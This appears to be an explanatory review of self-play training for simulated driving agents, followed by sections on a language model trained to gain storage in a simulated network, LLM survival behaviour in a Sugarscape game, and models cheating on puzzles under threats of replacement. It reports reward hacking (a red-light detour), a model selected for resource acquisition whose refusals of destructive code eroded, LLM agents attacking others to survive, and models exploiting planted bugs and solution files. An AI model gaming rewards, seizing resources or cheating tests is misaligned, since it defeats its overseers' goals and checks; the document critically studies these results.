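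Measuring safety and progress separately from the reward can reveal these problems. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained simulated road users on recorded traffic and let an engineer steer them towards different driving styles. One of their scores rose when a road user moved more slowly. An early version appeared to respond to this setting about six times as strongly as the final one.

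Separate measurements showed that 76% of the road users in the early version had stalled, and that their average speed was 61% of the speed in the recordings. In the final version, average speed was 95% of the recorded speed. But stalling and speed were not enough to judge the final version, because by the end of eight-second simulations its road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as those in the recordings.

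## Cars that learn to drive by sharing roads with copies of themselves

Training a car to drive in simulation requires other traffic, because whether it is safe to pull out in front of another car depends on what that car's driver does next. The other cars can follow a fixed formula, which makes them predictable, or replay recorded journeys, which leaves them unable to react. In self-play, copies or earlier versions of the policy being trained drive the other cars, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

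### One policy in every car

Details differ between systems, but training usually works like this:

1. The program places many cars on a map and gives each one its own destination.
2. Each car observes the road and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not where they are going.
3. The same neural network chooses an action for every car.
4. The program moves all the cars forward by a fraction of a second. Each car earns points for reaching its destination and loses points for collisions or leaving the road.
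5. In some systems a collision also ends the car's run, so it loses every reward it could still have collected.
6. The learning algorithm adjusts the network using the experience of all the cars, and the new version drives them in the next round.

This is reinforcement learning and not evolution, because even a crashed car's experience helps to improve the one network that drives them all.

The cars compete for space, but they also gain by avoiding each other. Suppose that two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. Going first is worth 1 point, letting the other car through is worth 0.9 because of the delay, and a crash is worth −1. If both wait, they lose more time and get 0.8 each. One car's results are then:

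| | The other car goes | The other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −1 | 1 |
| This car waits | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Each car scores most by going first, but scores more by going second than by crashing. Together, the two cars get 1.9 points if they take turns and −2 if neither gives way. In Sims's contests over the cube, by contrast, the two scores always averaged 1, so one creature could gain only at the other's expense.

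Cars that share a policy can take turns because they see the gap from different positions. The network might learn that the closer car goes first, or the faster one, or the one on the left. Any of these rules works if every car follows it, and the rewards don't favor the rule in the highway code.

### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator the team built at Apple. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In a full training run, the cars covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which would put the full run under $8,000.

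The cars trained on eight artificial maps with a total of 136 kilometres of road. The program stretched, skewed and flipped these maps to make 128 variants. The training used no human driving data. The same network controlled everything from large vehicles to agents the size of a pedestrian.

The researchers wanted the traffic to include many kinds of driver, so they drew each car's reward coefficients at random at the start of a run. These are some of the terms:

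| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | +1 |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −(0 to 1) |
| Harsh acceleration, per time step | −(0 to 0.1) |

A car that collided at 10 metres per second therefore lost between 1 and 4 points, while reaching a goal earned it 1 point. Other coefficients set how much a car gained from staying in its lane or lost by reversing. Each car received its own coefficients as inputs but could not see other cars' coefficients. Some cars drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic, so every car had to cope with driving styles it didn't know in advance. After training, the researchers could choose a car's driving style by setting its coefficients.

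Some of the simulated cars drove badly by design. Up to 5% occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The program left these cars' experience out of the training, so the network learned to deal with bad driving without learning to imitate it.

Discounting also affected the design of the traffic lights, because it makes rewards worth less the longer a driver waits for them. Gigaflow used a discount factor of 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. If the rewards beyond a light are worth 3 points, waiting 10 seconds reduces their value by about 0.10, and waiting a minute reduces it by 0.54. A driver that loses 0.3 points for running a red light should therefore wait if the delay is 10 seconds, but run the light if it is a minute. The researchers limited red lights to 10 seconds so that drivers with a high penalty would never gain by running one. The policy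 has no record of how long it has been waiting, and in tests it also waited at much longer lights.

Some skills took a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably.

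### Test scores and three million kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three sets of driving tests, without further training:

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

CARLA's routes last several minutes and include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes last 8 to 14 seconds and come from recordings of real traffic. Waymax has no combined score, so the researchers devised one.

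The other cars in the recorded scenes started where people had been driving, but then followed variants of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the test when it describes these scenes as driving "amidst human drivers". Gigaflow had also trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps, so only the nuPlan and Waymax maps were entirely new to it.

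The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers watched all 187 collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest either to IDM cars, for example when one swerved into the policy's car, or to scenes that began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. An outside assessor might have judged some of the collisions differently.

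In a longer test, 50 copies of the policy shared the roads, all set to drive cautiously. On average, a car travelled more than 3 million kilometres before it hit something or left the road, which took 17.5 years of driving at an average of about 20 kilometres an hour. For reference, the paper notes that people in the United States drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, or as little as 24,800 in San Francisco.

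But the comparison can't show that Gigaflow drives more safely than people, mainly because every other driver was a cautious copy of it. The figure measures how reliably the copies drive among one another. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, given the traffic lights regular timings and made every vehicle look 10 centimetres larger on each side.

### Ten thousand recorded scenes

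*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler reward and a network of only about 50,000 weights. Each car started from a position in recorded traffic, and its goal was the place its human driver had reached nine seconds later. It earned 1 point for getting there and lost 0.75 each time it collided or left the road.

A collision didn't end the run, and a car that crashed once but still reached its goal earned 0.25 points, more than a car that stayed parked. A car that could arrive safely still earned more by not crashing. After a day of training on one graphics processor, 99.81% of cars reached their goals in 10,000 scenes held out of training, while 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

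If each car drove for the full nine seconds, however, a collision rate of 0.44% would amount to nearly two collisions an hour. The researchers wanted reliable traffic for testing other systems, so they compared their cars with the two best entries in a 2024 competition to imitate recorded road users. Those entries collided in 5 to 6% of scenes and left the road in 6 to 12%, but they had learned by imitation, whereas training explicitly penalized the self-play cars for both failures.

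Each car vanished when it reached its goal. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives cars a reason to accelerate unnaturally, and that the road gets emptier and easier to drive on as cars leave.

### A self-play driver for Tartu

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to put a self-play driver on the streets of Tartu. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's general method but trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. The program placed 32 vehicles in an area of 200 by 200 metres, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians walking fixed paths.

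A car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route and smaller amounts for keeping to its lane and moving forward. It lost points for collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing a red light's stop line. As in Gigaflow, the program drew most of the coefficients at random. The penalty for a collision with another vehicle was

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and C lies between 0 and 1. If C was at least 0.5, the collision also ended the car's run, since a real journey ends with a crash. Hitting the edge of the road worked in the same way, with its own coefficient.

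This threshold makes a large difference. Suppose a car crashes at 10 metres per second with six waypoints left. If C is 0.5, it loses 1 point for the crash and the chance to earn 1.5 points from the remaining waypoints. If C is 0.49, it loses 0.98 points and can carry on to the next waypoint.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks. One was a Deep Sets model, which condenses all the nearby objects into a single summary, and the other was a Transformer, which compares the objects with one another. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of a route that a car completes by a factor that falls with each infraction. On the standard CARLA test routes, the networks did much worse than Gigaflow:

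| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Infraction factor (1 means none) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Weights in the network | 596,000 | 638,000 | About 6 million |
| Driving experience | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Maps used in training | Tartu | Tartu | Variants of CARLA's |

The last three rows show why we can't conclude from the scores whether Gigaflow's method works for other people. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, trained on far less driving, and were not trained on CARLA's roads. Sisask and colleagues found in early trials that larger networks were little better, but they did not test a larger network trained on as much driving as Gigaflow's. The two Tartu networks are also hard to compare with each other, because they had similar computing time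 but very different amounts of driving.

Unfamiliar maps can't explain the whole gap. Neither project trained on the Waymax maps, yet the Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes there, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Differences in the rules also lowered the CARLA scores. The group's map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated both as yield lines and didn't penalize cars for driving across them. CARLA penalizes a car for failing to stop at a stop sign, even if the junction is empty.

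### Traffic rules that emerged, and some that didn't

Sisask and colleagues then set up situations on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the Transformer had learned. It almost always turned from the correct lane. In 128 trials where the car started in the wrong lane, it failed to change lanes in time only once, although it often changed just one to three seconds before a left turn.

The cars did not reliably follow right of way. In 63 trials, a car on a main road and a car on a side road approached the same junction or roundabout and would have collided if neither had changed speed. Only the side road had a stop line, so a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait every time. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the trials.

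When the researchers reran the 63 trials with the stop lines hidden from the cars, only one result changed, so the cars were apparently deciding who should go first without using the lines. They had found a way to take turns that worked among copies of themselves but had little to do with traffic law.

Of 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched in the CARLA recordings, 62% happened when the car had no one to give way to. In another 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the line. The remaining 14% were dangerous because the car should have yielded and didn't stop.

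Pedestrians got mixed treatment. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 trials. The researchers then repeated the trials with the pedestrian already walking across:

| What the car did | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

Sisask and colleagues count the first two rows as yielding, which gives 85%. But a car that aims for the space behind a pedestrian is relying on that person to keep walking. That was a safe assumption in training, where pedestrians always followed fixed paths. A real pedestrian might hesitate or turn back. The cars had no reward for courtesy at crosswalks, and their inputs did not identify which objects were people.

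### Around the red light

In Tartu's simulator, each traffic light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for touching the line while it was red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car could use that lane to enter the junction on red without a penalty.

The researchers inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that 16% were detours of this kind. In the other 84%, they say, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. Training allowed this, but CARLA counts it as a violation unless the car is fully inside the junction. Only the detours were reward hacking, and they are more worrying than the other violations because the car was driving towards oncoming traffic.

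The reward discouraged driving against the traffic, but perhaps not enough. With the coefficients the researchers used for testing, a car lost 1 point for crossing a red line and about 0.025 points per tenth of a second for facing the wrong way. If the program compared the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane, a two-second detour would lose only 0.5 points. Waiting would avoid both penalties but delay the next waypoint, so the best choice would depend on how long the light stayed red.

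Sisask and colleagues suggest penalizing a car for driving through the junction at all while its light is red, so that the detour is penalized as much as crossing the line. They are puzzled that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, because as far as they know it modelled lights in much the same way. Stronger penalties for driving on the wrong side don't seem to be the reason, since at 10 metres per second the highest such penalty was about 0.28 points a second in Gigaflow and 0.25 in Tartu.

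### Drivers that expect others to give way

A driver trained with copies can learn to take risks that only the copies make safe. In the example of the gap, suppose that the other car gives way with probability y. The two choices are then worth

going: y × 1 − (1 − y) × 1 = 2y − 1

waiting: 0.8y + 0.9(1 − y) = 0.9 − 0.1y

Going is better if y is above about 0.905. This is how the choices compare in three kinds of traffic:

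| Other drivers | Chance that they give way | Value of going | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that nearly always yield | 95% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The same, but 15% of drivers never yield | 81% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Drivers with different habits | 60% | 0.20 | 0.84 |

In the first kind of traffic, a car with a good learning algorithm will learn to go. If it then meets drivers of the third kind, it will crash 40% of the time at such gaps. More practice with the same copies would only strengthen the habit. A policy can also lose skills it no longer needs with its current copies, just as coevolving robots forgot how to beat old opponents.

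The second row shows the benefit of varying the drivers in Gigaflow. A car that can't tell whether other drivers will yield has to be ready in case they don't. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they wanted a defensive driver that could stay safe without other people's cooperation, so they also added inattentive drivers and sudden braking.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested self-play drivers at intervals during 100 billion steps of training, both among copies of themselves and among IDM cars. More training did not close the gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic, whether the reward was simple or more detailed. The paper recommends Gigaflow's varied rewards as a remedy.

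Variety may not be enough, because the Tartu cars also trained with random coefficients. In CARLA they sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved, leaving the Tartu car stuck. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too much on others cooperating. Their cars had less practice than Gigaflow's, and the published training setup does not include Gigaflow's inattentive drivers or random braking.

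Their training records also show that a careful driver can do little alone to prevent collisions. About half of all collisions involved a car with a collision coefficient below 0.1, though fewer than a fifth of random pairs would include one. When one car in a pair had such a low coefficient, the other car's coefficient made little difference.

Self-play isn't always worth the extra training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car with a policy that also controlled up to ten surrounding vehicles. The self-play version received twice as many training updates but did not consistently perform better across six sets of tests.

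### Learning from human drivers

Since human drivers already share a set of habits, one remedy is to keep the self-play policy close to them. Chang and colleagues first trained a large model on recorded traffic to predict what a human driver would do next. During self-play, this reference model scored each action, and the learner's objective became

task reward + α × log(probability of the action under the reference model) − β × KL

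KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the reference model's. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

These terms sound similar but can favour different behaviour. Suppose that 60% of human drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. The middle term is higher for passing on the left, so training on it alone would make every car go left. KL is 0.51 for a policy that always goes left and zero for one that matches the human proportions. In the tests, most of the improvement came from KL. Adding it to the task reward raised the realism score from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding only the middle term lowered it to 0.69.

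Chang and colleagues compared their method, SPACeR, with plain self-play and with human-regularized PPO, an earlier method by Cornelisse and Vinitsky that keeps the learner close to a smaller imitation policy. The scores measure how closely simulated road users match recorded ones:

| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 0.648 |
| Human-regularized PPO | 0.716 | 0.668 |
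| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.729 |

The reference model trained only by imitation scored higher for vehicles, at 0.766, but it ran about ten times slower and its cars left the road more often. With SPACeR, the researchers could also remove the reward for reaching a goal, which had given the cars a reason to rush, without making the driving less realistic.

Cars can get a higher realism score without obeying the law. In one scene, the SPACeR car safely went straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a parking lot, but it got a low score for its use of the map. The score can also reward a car for repeating a collision that appears in a recording only because of sensor errors. It doesn't measure whether pedestrians use crosswalks, so it can't show whether SPACeR would have prevented the failures in Tartu.

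### Writing the rules into the reward

Designers can also penalize traffic violations directly. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from Applied Intuition that checks for red-light violations, wrong-way driving and failure to stop at stop signs. A car must stay below a certain speed for a short time before it may pass a stop sign. The simulator can take points away for a violation, and it can also stop or remove the car.

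TerraZero also adds road users and obstacles that the learner's policy doesn't control, including IDM cars, pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, crashed vehicles and construction zones. Wu and colleagues say this helps break the symmetry of training a policy against itself.

Their policy scored 94.19 on the nuPlan tests, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8, but it had trained on nuPlan's maps and Gigaflow had not. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations, so the result can't show whether the traffic-light penalties worked. Replaying the recorded human drivers scores only 82.05 because a recording can't respond when the simulated traffic around it changes, so a higher score doesn't mean that a policy drives better than people.

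Explicit penalties suit rules that a program can check easily, such as stopping at a red light. But Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to check whether a car has yielded at a line, because that depends on what the other driver would otherwise have done. They suggest combining self-play with human data for rules like this. A penalty for driving past someone waiting at a crosswalk would be easier to add.

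### From the simulator to the street

A car can misjudge how a bicycle moves or fail to see it, and neither human data nor traffic penalties help with these problems. In Gigaflow, every road user moves like a car, even those the size of a pedestrian. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together but gives each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving.

Most self-play drivers also receive a list of nearby objects, whereas a real car has to find them with its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains cars from simulated camera views instead. Its method builds on DAgger, in which the learner drives and a teacher supplies the correct action for each situation the learner gets into. This requires less experience than reinforcement learning, which matters because images take much longer to produce and process than lists of objects.

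Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and say their policy would have to be transferred to real vehicles before anyone could judge it on the road. The results from Cornelisse, Chang, Sisask, Wu and their colleagues also come from simulators, although some of the scenes began as recordings of real traffic.

Sisask and colleagues consider their simulated cars' collision and off-road rates too high for Tartu's streets. They expect to have an accurate map there, but the simulated cars also have perfect information about every vehicle they can observe. They plan to add detection errors and objects hidden behind walls, so that a car has to allow for traffic it can't see.

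## A language model trained on the storage space it gains

Rewards for self-play cars kept failing to account for some behaviour, such as detouring around a red light. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) claim in *Survival is the Only Reward* to avoid this problem by using no designed reward. They trained a language model with 7 billion weights on records of its own actions, keeping only those that increased the storage space available to it in a simulated computer network. Storage can hold copies of an agent and its data, so they treat gaining it as survival. They conclude that the model can't optimise a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

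### From actions to training data

The simulated network consists of containers, which are isolated Linux systems with their own files, passwords and permissions. Each attempt to gain space goes like this:

1. The prompt states the overall goal, which is to find and free up space for future backups.
2. The model writes code to learn something new about its surroundings.
3. It lists strategies for gaining space.
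4. It writes code to carry out one of them.
5. If any code fails, the program returns it with the error message, and the model has up to three chances to correct it.
6. The program measures the change in available storage.

If the attempt gained space, the program adds every prompt and response that contributed to it to the training data, including first drafts that the model later had to correct. Otherwise it leaves the attempt out. When a run has produced 4,500 rows of data, the researchers add 500 rows of older programming questions and answers to preserve the model's general skills. They then fine-tune the model on this data, adjusting the already trained network to make the recorded responses more likely, and use the new version to produce the next dataset.

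Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model and changes only a small set of added weights, so what one version learns can reach the next only through the training data.

The selection rule is a minimal criterion, because a gain of any size lets an attempt into the training data. This favours reliable strategies over productive ones. Suppose the model knows two strategies. One works in 80% of attempts and frees 100 megabytes, while the other works in 20% and frees 1,000. If each version copies the mix of successful attempts in the latest dataset, the model changes like this:

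| Version | Attempts using the reliable strategy | Attempts that gain space | Average space per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 140 MB |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 104 MB |
| 3 | 94% | 76% | 87 MB |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 82 MB |

The model succeeds more often but frees less space. In the real experiment, the average space freed per attempt went up, so the reliable strategies must have freed a fair amount.

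### Terese, Miri and Katalin

Dodgson and colleagues started with three identical copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an openly available model, and named the lineages Terese, Miri and Katalin. Up to version 5, each lineage trained on all of its own past data. After that, Terese kept using all of its data, Miri used only its last three datasets, and Katalin was supposed to use its three best-scoring ones.

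The researchers tested every version in three separate runs of 100 attempts, which were not used for training. The table shows the percentage of total storage that the model freed, with 95% intervals.

| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Highest average | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 0.031 ± 0.014 | 0.128 ± 0.028 | 0.171 ± 0.064 (version 10) | 0.166 ± 0.009 |
| Miri | 0.034 ± 0.018 | 0.062 ± 0.020 | 0.113 ± 0.129 (version 9) | 0.090 ± 0.019 |
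| Katalin | 0.043 ± 0.004 | 0.089 ± 0.012 | 0.116 ± 0.027 (version 10) | 0.057 ± 0.013 |

Many of the intervals are wide because each comes from only three runs. The interval for Miri's highest average extends below zero, although a share of space freed cannot be negative.

Terese clearly improved, but more than half of its gain came from the first round of training, which raised its share to 0.109. From version 3 to version 9, the share stayed between 0.127 and 0.136. Some of the skill carried over to a Windows-based system, where the original model freed 3.6% of the space, while Terese's second version freed 13.7% and its last 15.7%.

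The paper presents Miri as its breakthrough because the lineage improved without an ever-growing dataset, and says the method supports "indefinite" improvement. Between versions 8 and 13, Miri's share rose from 0.089 to 0.120 in the runs that produced training data, but its score in the separate tests rose only from 0.087 to 0.090.

The experiment can't show how much the choice of data mattered, because it had only one lineage per regime. All three lineages followed the same rules up to version 5, but by then Terese already freed twice as much space as Miri. Chance differences in the first datasets may have caused this, since each version learns from what earlier versions happened to do. After version 5, Terese gained 0.038 and Miri 0.028, a much smaller difference than the final scores suggest.

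The amount of data Terese used is also unclear. The paper reports that Terese's last version trained on 60,000 rows, four times as many as Miri's, but the published settings list a maximum of 17,000 examples. If that limit applied, the two lineages trained on similar amounts of data.

### Fewer strategies and a collapse

Over the generations, the models merged or dropped strategies far more often than they invented new ones. Dodgson and colleagues call this "negative-space learning", or learning by elimination. They represent each strategy y as a point φ(y), placed so that strategies with similar descriptions are close together, and define diversity as

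D = average of ‖φ(y) − μ‖²

where μ is the average position of all the strategies. Maps of the strategies from the first and last versions show tighter clusters at the end. But the paper leaves a placeholder where it should name its clustering method, so it doesn't say how the researchers decided that two strategies were distinct.

Concentrating on what works can be efficient. The first datasets took five to seven days to collect, and later ones only 10 to 15 hours. But such narrowing can also be premature convergence, and Terese's long plateau is consistent with either explanation. If a strategy disappears from three of Miri's datasets in a row, the next version can recover it only from the original model's training or by finding it again. Testing the final models on networks that reward an abandoned strategy would show whether the narrowing made them less capable.

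Katalin's share fell from 0.105 at version 11 to 0.058 at version 12. Dodgson and colleagues blame training on peak performances from different periods, which gave the model successful but incompatible strategies. They describe version 13's share of 0.057 as evidence of continued degradation.

The published lists of training data don't fit this explanation well. Katalin's versions 6, 7, 8 and 11 used the same dataset numbers as Miri's, so the two regimes differed in only four versions. Version 12 trained on datasets 8, 10 and 11 instead of the 9, 10 and 11 it would have used under Miri's rule, so most of its data was recent. Version 13 trained on the same three datasets as version 12 and scored almost the same, which suggests that this combination reliably produces a poor model rather than that the decline continued.

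The paper also gives three accounts of how Katalin's data was chosen. One passage says the researchers used the datasets with the highest share of code that ran successfully, a heading says those with the most space freed, and the formal definition selects the three best individual attempts. None of these explains version 10, which trained on dataset 9 but not on dataset 5:

| | Dataset 5 | Dataset 9 |
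|---|---|---|
| Code that ran | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| Share of space freed | 0.132 | 0.113 |

The choice of data may still have caused the collapse. Version 11, which trained on datasets 8, 9 and 10, did well, so the problem apparently came from replacing dataset 9 with dataset 11. Training several copies on each combination would show whether dataset 11 was the cause.

### Is storage a proxy?

Measuring storage has an advantage over asking another language model to judge the code. The program runs the code and checks the result, so code that only looks plausible gains nothing. The storage measurement can still be a proxy for the intended goal, even though it is hard to fake.

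Storage was a proxy for persistence in this experiment. The researchers collected a full dataset from each version and then trained the next, regardless of how much space the model had freed. Katalin's version 12 freed about half as much as version 11 but still completed its run. By contrast, an agent in an energy-budget world dies if it stops finding food.

The rule also doesn't account for what happens to the network afterwards. If the model damages a network so badly that it becomes unusable, the program generates a new one, and an action that gained space while causing this damage would still qualify as training data. The paper's abstract states that only behaviours that "preserve the possibility of future interaction" spread, but the formal section acknowledges that the rule tests a strategy only in its current environment and puts no explicit pressure on it to keep working later.

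A year earlier, in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, much of the same team (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) had instead called storage an "unbounded numeric reward" and suggested trading profits or social media followers as alternatives. They also proposed that the amount of space a program occupies could measure its intelligence. The later results count against that idea, because Terese's share of space freed rose fivefold while its first-attempt score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 77.6% to 75.6%.

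From the first attempt, the prompt includes an instruction to free up space, so training makes the model better at carrying out that instruction, although Dodgson and colleagues write that instructions to improve are not the reason the system learns. A run with a neutral prompt could show whether selection would produce the same behaviour without the instruction.

The researchers also wanted to see how long the model would take to stop refusing to write potentially destructive code. A rule that counts only the space gained does not reward refusals.

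None of this shows that the model cheated. But the absence of a score is not enough to show that proxy optimisation is "impossible", since organisms in worlds without scores have exploited the rules that governed their survival.

### First drafts that always failed

As training went on, more of Terese's code eventually ran, but less of it ran on the first attempt. In the runs that produced training data, Terese's first-attempt success rate rose from 11% in version 1 to 55% in version 3, then fell to zero in version 6 and stayed there. Katalin's rate also stayed at zero from version 6 on. Miri's varied, reaching 25% in some versions and zero in others.

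Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to write failing code deliberately, because error messages provided useful information. Corrections carried no penalty, so a model could use them to explore. This is possible, but the main evidence for it is that first-attempt success fell while overall success rose. The paper reports no test that removed or penalised the corrections, or that checked whether failed code produced more useful messages than working code.

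Selection could produce the same pattern without any deliberate failure. Suppose short programs always run the first time but gain space in only 10% of attempts, while longer ones always need a correction but gain space in 40%. If the model starts by writing equal numbers of each, longer programs make up 80% of the attempts that gain space in the first dataset and 94% in the second. The share of programs that run the first time falls from 50% to 6% in two rounds because longer programs gain space more often, even though the errors provide no benefit.

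A simple bad habit could also explain a rate of exactly zero. If the model always omits something in its first draft and adds it after seeing the error, successful attempts will contain that omission, and training will teach the next version to repeat it. Terese's HumanEval score shows that it could still write code that worked the first time on other prompts.

Terese's results in the separate tests are hard to reconcile with a fixed strategy of failing the first attempt. In those tests, version 9 succeeded on the first attempt 31% of the time and version 11 did so 35% of the time, although neither had done so in the runs that produced training data. The models and the program that generated the networks were the same, so some other difference between the two kinds of run must have affected the results.

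### Survival behaviour without survival training

Before this training, Qwen could already free 3 to 4% of the storage. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about people trying to stay alive, so they may already show some survival behaviour when placed in a simulation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for this behaviour in eight commercial models that had no training in the test world.

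The experiment used a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from 1996 in which agents compete for food on a grid. A move uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and each food item gives 50. Agents can share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt contains these rules but no goal. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially.

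In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food. The researchers repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told agents to collect a treasure that lay beyond poison and warned them that stepping on it would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy, standard prompt | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
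|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The table shows no instinct common to all eight models. Five never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless conclude that pretraining on human text gives models survival-oriented habits. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that never attacked, which doesn't fit their claim that larger models are more aggressive.

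The rates are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one with the extra sentence, and a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

The prompt may also have encouraged some of the behaviour. It told agents that they would die if their energy ran out, and that they could "attack and kill" others to get energy. Agents behaved similarly in preliminary tests that changed this phrase to "attack" or "attack and eliminate", but these prompts still included attacking as a way to get energy.

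An agent may avoid the poison without putting its survival above the task. If it expects to die before reaching the treasure, entering the poison would not help it complete the task. The models that always obeyed advanced an average of 6.7 steps north, compared with about 13 or 14 when the path was safe, so they may have died on the way.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. All eight models were commercial products, which developers train further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. That further training could explain why one model attacks and another shares. To separate the two, researchers would have to test the same model before and after the later stages.

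### Threats of replacement

If a prompt can bring out survival behaviour, a threat to a model's existence might make it more willing to cheat. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with five newer models on three puzzles: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. They planted a bug in each game's code and a file containing the solution, and the program recorded whether a model used either to cheat.

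The researchers used prompts with three levels of pressure. At the mildest level, they only told the model to win. At the second, they promised rewards for winning quickly and threatened punishment for losing. At the strongest, they added that the model's existence depended on winning and that another model would replace it if it failed or played too slowly.

The level of pressure had little effect on how often the models cheated. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater pressure, which Roth and colleagues call counterintuitive and do not explain. Each model played 30 games at each level, ten per puzzle, so if a model normally cheats in 20% of games, a change of less than about 20 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

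These prompts only threatened replacement. Models that lost a game were not replaced, and they did not learn from the outcomes. The puzzle results therefore can't show what would happen if models that failed to cheat really were replaced.

Other changes had clearer effects. Most models cheated more as the puzzles became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it. Roth and colleagues caution that some apparent cheating may be accidental, since a model might open a file while exploring or trigger a bug without understanding it.
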